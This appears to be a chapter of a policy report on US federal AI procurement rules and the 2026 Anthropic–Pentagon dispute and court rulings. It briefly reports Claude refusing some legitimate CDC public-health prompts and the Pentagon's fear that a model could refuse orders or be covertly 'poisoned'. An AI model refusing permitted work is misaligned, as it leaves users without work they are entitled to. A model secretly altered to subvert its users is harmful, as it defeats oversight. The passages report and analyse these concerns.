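In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order against federal purchases of models with built-in "ideological biases or social agendas". Under its two "Unbiased AI Principles", models must seek the truth, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and must be ideologically neutral. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply these principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their procurement policies.

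According to Lawfare, every vendor has to supply basic documents, including its acceptable use policy and a model or system card, which describes how the developer built and tested the model. Users also need a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For some purchases, agencies may ask about system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything), safety filters and the results of bias tests. A seller that didn't develop the model must disclose any controls it has added to modify the output, as Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains.

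OMB wants agencies to specify which of these requirements are "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. If a vendor then refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default, which is worse for the vendor than an ordinary cancellation because it can count against later bids. The word "material" also matters under the False Claims Act, because a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment can owe three times the government's losses.

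Individual departments have turned the memorandum into their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, issued mandatory policy for all its offices, including the agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

Hickok (2026) objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and leaves existing contracts with little scrutiny. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only "to the extent practicable". Self-evaluation is a serious weakness because there is no generally accepted test of political neutrality, so a vendor can choose one that its model passes.

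GSA's drafts would have let the government run its own secret benchmarks at any time. In the March draft, GSA asked only for "commercial efforts" to comply and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. In the June draft, it removed the example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance and extended the rule to training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The final clause is much milder. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), contractors must use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

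Agencies still have to follow M-26-04, which expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It doesn't apply to national security systems, though the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that OMB encouraged agencies to follow it there too. Large developers can probably comply with little extra work, since most already publish usage policies and system cards.

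### Government data

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets the general rules on data for solicitations issued at least 180 days later. Contracts must settle who owns the data and any custom work, and vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against vendor lock-in, for instance by ensuring they can move their data to another supplier.

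The GSA clause turns these principles into duties. The government owns what its staff type into the model, the model's replies, and any custom development, while the developer keeps ownership of its underlying model. Contractors must separate government data from other customers' data, generally store it only on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services, and delete it when the contract ends.

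In its June draft, GSA asked for automated controls that would keep a supplier's staff from seeing any government data. Such controls make sense for confidential work, but they would also have prevented staff from reading suspicious conversations, which is one way developers find misuse and strange model behaviour.

The clause also covers foreign influence. GSA's March draft prohibited foreign AI components, which would have ruled out much open-source software. Under the final version, contractors must "maximize" their use of systems that companies develop and run in the United States and that foreign governments can't control. They must also disclose whether they have modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements. A developer that had adjusted its model for the European Union's AI Act would presumably have to disclose that.

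### Weights, testing and incidents

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run a copy without the developer's safeguards. FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cloud security levels give some protection against this, because they require the service that hosts the model to have access controls, encryption and monitoring. But an assessment covers only that service. It normally excludes the developer's research computers, which may also store the same weights or those of a newer model. Classified networks add isolation and vetted staff, but these also protect only the government's copy.

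The civilian purchasing rules protect model weights mainly from the agencies buying the AI. OMB advised agencies not to demand weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). GSA's June draft of its AI contract clause also exempted weights from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

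Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act comes closest to a general requirement. It directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and then to apply it to contractors. The framework must address theft and tampering. A developer has no obligations under this section until its contract includes the framework.

Testing before release remains voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 authorised the National Security Agency to decide which advanced systems count as "covered frontier models" and to set up a way for developers to submit them for review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The government does not require this review before buying a system.

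GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to make a reasonable effort to give agencies at least 30 days to try a new major version of a model, or 15 days for a minor one, before withdrawing the old one. The trial would have helped an agency find out whether an update broke its own system, but it would not have tested whether the model was safe to release. Hegseth's strategy puts pressure on the Pentagon's own checks by requiring them to fit within 30 days of a model's release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

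Of the three items, GSA clearly requires only incident reporting. If an incident affects a covered model and may compromise government data, the contractor must report it within 72 hours of discovering it and then send daily updates. A developer would therefore not have to tell GSA that thieves had copied an unreleased model, or that a model had deceived its testers in a laboratory, unless government data was at risk.

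The table sets out the main conditions.

| Condition | Legal source | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Hegseth's directive, January 2026 | Pentagon buyers; developers that sign the term | Refusal to buy; contract remedies |
| No ideological bias | July 2025 executive order; M-26-04 | Agencies; vendors through their contracts | Correction, then termination for default |
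| Reasonable efforts on accuracy and objectivity | GSA clause | GSA contractors selling covered AI | Contract remedies |
| No training on government data without consent | M-25-22; GSA clause | Vendors through their contracts | Contract remedies |
| Incident report within 72 hours | GSA clause | GSA contractors selling covered AI | Contract remedies |
| Security of the hosting service | FedRAMP; Pentagon cloud rules | Whoever runs the service | Loss or refusal of authorization |
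| Security of AI systems, including weights | Defence authorization act, section 1513 | The Pentagon; contractors later | None against developers until it is in their contracts |
| Review before release | June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | None |

### From solicitation to remedy

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to draft replies to claimants and buys it from the developer through GSA.

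1. The contracting officer decides whether the clause applies. It does, because the model is a "material feature" of the purchase and officials will enter claimants' details. If the agency were buying a word processor with a minor AI feature, the clause would delete itself.
2. The developer offers its product with the documents that M-26-04 requires. By signing the contract it accepts the clause, and it then has to disclose matters such as changes made for foreign governments.
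3. During the contract, the developer reports incidents and significant changes to the model. It must also make available a summary of the steps that the system recorded, such as which documents it retrieved, though not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.
4. If an official finds biased answers, the agency asks for a correction. Under M-26-04, it can terminate for default if the developer refuses.

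GSA sends companies already in its catalogue a "mass modification" that adds the clause to their contracts. A supplier that does not accept within 60 days may lose its place in the catalogue, according to Bradley (2026). Only a few developers could hope to negotiate individual exceptions.

Buying the same model from a cloud reseller adds another company to the chain. Several developers sold this way in 2025 while they waited for FedRAMP authorization, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The reseller signs the contract, so it is responsible for breaches. It must pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data, and it can use their written attestations and existing audit reports to show that they are able to comply.

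Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor remains responsible even if it doesn't control the model. A developer might update its model and weaken a safeguard without telling the reseller, which would then fail to notify the agency as required. The reseller can protect itself only through its private contract with the developer. A large company such as Amazon may be able to insist on suitable terms, but a small integrator would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms and bear the risk.

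Contract conditions are hard to apply to developers of open-weight models. GSA's June draft gave separate duties to four roles: the developer, the operator that hosts the model, the integrator that adapts it, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. PSC called the duties unworkable for open-weight developers, which may not know that a contractor has downloaded their model. The final clause appears to leave these developers out, since a company that only publishes weights never handles the agency's data, in which case the clause binds only the integrator.

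### Uniform terms or regulation by contract?

Uniform terms have practical advantages for the government. A small agency without AI specialists gets the same protection for its data as a large department, and a vendor doesn't have to negotiate dozens of contracts. A common clause also makes it harder for a developer to win concessions from whichever agency needs its product most. On military uses, officials can argue that they, unlike a company that writes a usage policy, answer to Congress and the courts for their decisions.

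The first GSA draft fits Tillipman's criticism of "regulation by contract" because it got little of the public deliberation that a statute gets. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that GSA released it in a routine update to its catalogue, not through the usual rulemaking process. Companies initially had two weeks to comment on a clause that would have overridden their terms of service.

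GSA ran a better process for the June draft. It published the draft in the Federal Register, took comments for almost seven weeks and held a public listening session. But the final clause took effect as a "class deviation", an approved departure from the existing regulations, so contractors are complying with it before GSA has finished the formal rulemaking that is supposed to follow.

Public comments clearly influenced the result, since GSA dropped or narrowed most of the terms that industry disliked. But the best-organised commenters represented sellers. They included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), and BSA, a software trade group that warned that even the June draft would limit federal access to cutting-edge AI. Sellers have good reasons to contest licences, liability and paperwork, but little reason to ask for stricter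 security or testing. People whose benefit claims will be decided with the help of a model have no comparable lobby. A bill in Congress would attract lobbyists too, but legislators would at least have to vote on it in public.

These conditions also may not last. M-26-04 has an expiry date, and a future defence secretary could cancel Hegseth's directive with another memo. A developer that expects a condition to disappear within two years may add a temporary setting for government customers rather than change how it trains its models.

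In June 2026 Trump issued a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, he used it to tell defence and intelligence agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. A supplier could therefore meet every term of its contract and still lose it because of how it behaved elsewhere.

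## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and every military contractor. A federal court in California struck down most of that response in August. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the part that excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

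### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided the first of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in weapons that kill without human control.

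These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. If an officer had used Claude to build profiles of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from the press, and its main remedy would have been a claim for breach of contract. At first, the Pentagon did not treat the prohibitions as a security problem. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 award.

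The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", the term Hegseth made standard policy in January. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection about weapons, but they would mostly strengthen the one about surveillance because they can combine scattered records more effectively.

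### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

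Alternatively, Hegseth said, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private production for national defence. The Pentagon would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to military systems or as essential to them. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the danger lay only in the contract terms, which compulsion would have removed. If he feared sabotage, compulsion would have made little sense, because it would have given Anthropic more reason to resent the military. The government never invoked the Act against Anthropic.

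On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Lawyers call this a secondary boycott, because it pressures a company through its business partners. Read literally, the ban would have forced Amazon, which serves the military and offers Claude to its cloud customers, to choose between the military and Anthropic.

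Civilian agencies acted within hours. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The State Department told staff in an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments followed over the next week, and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons sent Anthropic orders to stop work.

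The formal justification came after the announcements. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday, 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes, Section 3252 and FASCSA. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letter the same day.

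Anthropic read the designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had described it in his post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation affected only their use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI published three limits on the Pentagon's use of OpenAI models, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and assign engineers with security clearances to the work.

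The contract language OpenAI released was less absolute. It allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, and prohibited using them to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the agreement referred to those rules as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

After criticism from users and employees, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement in early March. The Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the models without a further change to the contract. The word "intentionally" could still allow the models to be used on information about Americans that an agency collects while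 looking for something else.

On surveillance, the amended agreement came fairly close to what Anthropic had asked for. This suggests the Pentagon could accept a written limit if it was framed as an application of existing law. Anthropic wanted its prohibitions to hold regardless of what the law allowed. In an internal memo that leaked on 4 March, Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He apologised for the tone the next day.

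### What the department argued

The department's best argument is that accountable officials, not a software supplier, should decide how to use force. A company that reserves the right to forbid a lawful mission has some control over military policy, even if it intends to use that control rarely. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, backed the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

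Michael gave the example of a meeting on 4 December 2025, in which he said Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the calls would have been a way to relax that policy. But a commander who needed an exception within minutes would still have depended on the company to answer in time.

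The department also feared that Claude itself might refuse an order. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. Public health researchers have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, which a commercial chatbot may refuse to discuss. Claude could therefore obstruct lawful government work, but the episode is weak evidence about military systems because the CDC was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

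A new contract would not have removed this second danger, because Claude would have kept the refusals it learned in training. Thorough testing addresses the danger more directly, and the Pentagon already tested each version of Claude before deploying it.

### What Anthropic argued

Anthropic claimed in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. If that is right, the Pentagon was fighting over a principle or future uses. The company denied wanting any part in operational decisions. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company seeking a veto over the military would be unlikely to do.

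Anthropic argued mainly that the government had punished it because Amodei had criticised the government in public, which would violate the First Amendment. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and bought from someone else. Instead, the government announced a permanent ban across all agencies, told private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, and gave it a label that Congress had created for saboteurs.

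### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because a challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) has to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin, who heard the other claims, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and issued her final ruling on 27 August.

On retaliation, the law first required Anthropic to show three things:

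- it had engaged in protected speech
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak
- the speech was a substantial reason for the response

Lin found all three. The government did not dispute the second, and its own statements helped prove the third. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk rose when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

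The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin was not convinced. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and the government's lawyers had said that the department worried about secret changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the department's terms on 27 February, which badly weakened the government's claim that refusing those terms caused it.

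Lin also found that Section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. She read this as describing covert acts such as inserting malicious code, which are quite different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term.

The department had changed its technical argument during the lawsuit. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the government stopped making that argument and claimed instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that many other suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon decided whether to install any new version.

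The Pentagon also failed to follow several procedures. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that none were available but discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

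Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by not giving the company notice and a chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the secondary boycott, although he had never withdrawn the boycott.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Although her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment, it left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

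### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military technology during a war. The United States had begun fighting Iran within days of the break with Anthropic.

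At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting.

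The two statutes use similar language, but the differences mattered a great deal.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Hostile intent | Required, according to Lin | Not required, according to the majority; required, according to Henderson |
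| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Designation struck down, 27 August | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September |

The majority concluded that to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and that to "deny" a function can mean declining to allow it. On this reading, the court had to consider "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes this line from the opinion, and was published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

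Anthropic trained Claude and could offer new versions, so it could influence how the model behaved. The majority considered that influence enough to uphold the blacklisting, even though the company had no access to deployed models. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

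Henderson thought Congress had written FASCSA to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would be "manipulating" its product.

The text gives each side some support. The word "maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. Henderson has the stronger argument about consequences. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by saying it will cut off a customer that doesn't pay. The majority's definition does not clearly exclude that case, so the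 company's protection would depend largely on the Pentagon's restraint.

### Did the government punish speech?

The two rulings' interpretations of the statutes are compatible. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that Section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The majority held that FASCSA is broader than Section 3252.

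The courts disagreed more directly about the government's motive. Both accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had acted against the company. Judge Lin found that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection", because it thought Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term that he considered essential.

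Lin and the D.C. Circuit may have reached different conclusions partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin considered the whole response, including Trump's order and the secondary boycott, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace a supplier. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A contract dispute alone is a much more plausible explanation for that narrower measure.

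The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incident. An Anthropic executive had asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about the use of Claude in a military operation. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that he had no objection to Claude's use in that situation. If Lin is right, the incident gave the Pentagon little reason to expect obstruction from Anthropic.

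According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit also treated the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice as a harmless error. Anthropic responded after the decision but didn't change Hegseth's mind. He had already announced publicly that his decision was final, which made the chance to respond less meaningful.

Lin's view of the motive is more persuasive when the measures are taken as a whole. A government that only wanted to replace a supplier did not need to forbid business between Anthropic and unrelated companies. Michael's "very close" email also suggests that the Pentagon was ready to keep using Claude on the right terms. This fits the D.C. Circuit's view that the dispute was about a contract, but makes the warnings of a security threat hard to take seriously.

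On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026). No decision was known by early December. Such requests rarely succeed, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

### How far did the exclusion go?

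The Pentagon did not stop using Claude at once. On 5 March its chief information officer gave offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. By late September the deadline had moved to the end of that month. Claude meanwhile remained in use during the war with Iran, including through Palantir's Maven. It is unclear when the Pentagon ended its direct contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled them in March, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated.

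The overlapping court orders also caused confusion. In April the Pentagon could still apply the FASCSA exclusion, but Lin's order had blocked the wider ban. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* cited reports that the administration was letting employees and contractors keep using Claude.

Even after its victory in September, the Pentagon was slow to apply the exclusion widely. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it had to do before the ban could apply broadly. A contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer instructs it to in writing. Where the ban applies, it covers work on the Pentagon contract, so a company that builds aircraft for the Air Force could normally still use Claude in its marketing department. The company would have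 to keep that use separate from its Pentagon work and be able to prove it.

The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, the company announced that it would make the model available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's opinion said that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying Mythos. The D.C. Circuit considered the government's continuing work with Anthropic too limited to undermine the exclusion. But the government has less power to threaten Anthropic if it wants the company's newest model, particularly when that model could help protect the government's own systems.

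Civilian agencies could return to Claude under Lin's orders, and in October GSA signed its new discount agreement with Anthropic.

### What did it cost Anthropic?

Government contracts brought in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so its direct losses from them were small. But the company told Lin that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue in 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". By comparison, the Pentagon had recorded about $2 million under Anthropic's 2025 award.

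That was a forecast of what would happen if the measures stayed in force, and Anthropic had an interest in making it sound serious. There is less evidence of losses that had already occurred, but it is more reliable. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner that had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, but the public evidence does not establish a figure that large.

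Anthropic's annualised revenue still more than quadrupled between February and the third quarter, before its November stock listing. The government cited some of this growth as proof that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave that argument little weight because she had blocked most of the measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Nobody knows how many customers would have left if the secondary boycott had lasted a year, or how much faster Anthropic would have grown without the dispute.

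In terms of the earlier model, R was very small and the threats made S very large, yet Anthropic still refused. It may have considered the two exceptions non-negotiable, so that C had no practical limit. It also expected to win in court, since it promised to sue the same day Hegseth made his announcement, and a good chance of winning reduces S. Some of its customers and potential employees probably also admired the refusal. Claude rose to first place in the App Store, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

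There is no public sign that Anthropic has since given up either exception. But the Pentagon showed other suppliers that a refusal could put far more than a contract at risk. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared that the government could treat them the same way without any findings or process. A smaller company might not survive the weeks it takes to get a court order, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it could not be confident of getting one.

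## Has government buying changed what developers do?

Anthropic kept its two exceptions despite threats to much of its business. Between 2024 and 2026 its competitors dropped several of their restrictions on military work, and the leading American developers adapted products for government use. It is harder to establish that purchases caused those changes, because American politics, the developers' finances and the models' abilities also changed in those years.

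A change counts here as an effect of procurement if it meets three conditions:

- It followed a purchase, a purchasing condition or documented talks about working for the government.
- It served a need of that buyer.
- Nothing else explains it better. The main alternatives are private demand, law, government threats unrelated to purchases, and what the founders already believed.

Talks count because a company often has to change a rule before it can sign anything. The last condition requires judgement, but one useful check is whether developers with little to gain from government sales made the same change.

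### Rules on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then removed "military and warfare" without announcing it, as The Intercept revealed in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy still prohibited using OpenAI's products to develop weapons or injure people.

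OpenAI explained the change by citing its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It told The Washington Times (2024) that it "was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old wording. DARPA had announced the competition behind this work in 2023, so the project came before the change.

The main rival explanation comes from Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, who described the change in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) as part of a broader update to reflect new uses of the company's products. That explains why OpenAI rewrote the page, but not why it removed this particular phrase. She also said that many people thought the old "blanket prohibition" ruled out projects the company wanted to pursue. The case therefore meets all three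 conditions fairly well, although OpenAI was probably attracted by access to government work in general rather than the money in one DARPA project.

The old ban on military use had not kept the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models. TechRadar reported that, according to OpenAI employees, the Pentagon had used them in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which had its own policies. Removing the ban let OpenAI work directly with a customer that Microsoft, its largest investor, already served.

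Google's change is harder to attribute to procurement. In 2018 the company gave up Project Maven, then a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after its employees protested. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Google dropped that list on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, Google executives cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. No known contract required the change, and Google's $200 million Pentagon award came five months later. Fortune (2025) noted that Google made the change weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

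Procurement was probably one of several causes of Google's decision. Google may also have wanted to please the new administration, or to avoid losing ground to competitors that already accepted military work. Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, although it charges nothing for the weights.

Google's employees also had less influence than in 2018. In April 2026 nearly 600 of them signed a letter opposing a deal for classified work, but Google went ahead with it, according to Fortune (2026). In the earlier model, this means C had fallen, so the Pentagon could get Google's agreement with a smaller reward.

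Google still turned down some work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Models built for government

Claude Gov is the clearest case of a product that exists because of government customers. Anthropic built it using their feedback and offers it only to American national security agencies. Compared with ordinary Claude, it refuses less often when handling classified information, works in more of the languages that intelligence agencies need, and interprets cybersecurity data better. It can run on top-secret systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

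Earlier use by defence and intelligence agencies probably led Anthropic to build Claude Gov. Private demand can't explain it, since a bank has no use for a model that handles classified documents. The founders' views are a more serious alternative, because Anthropic has long said that it wants to help the United States keep its lead in AI, but that goal doesn't explain such specific features without customers who asked for them. The $200 million Pentagon award can't be the cause either, because the Pentagon was using Claude Gov in March 2025, four months before the award.

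Under the 2025 prototype agreements, all four developers agreed not only to sell access to a model but also to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis through discussion. In return, officials could give them test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats, partly to inform how the companies developed and released their technology. These terms are reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

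The agreements also provided for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If the developers did this, the Pentagon influenced what they worked on. But the documents record only what the companies promised, and the government redacted many of the later deliverables. The sums were also small. At $500,000 a year per engineer, the roughly $2 million recorded for each company would pay for two engineers for two years.

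Developers have also created sales organisations for government customers. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government in June 2025 together with its Pentagon award, and xAI announced Grok for Government on the day of its own award. Their timing and purpose are consistent with a response to procurement. But a sales division mostly changes how a company packages its models, so these launches are weak evidence of a change in research priorities.

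### What Chinese developers sell

A developer's customers seem to affect what it builds. Zhipu mostly installs models on customers' own computers, while MiniMax, which operates under the same laws, mostly sells consumer products.

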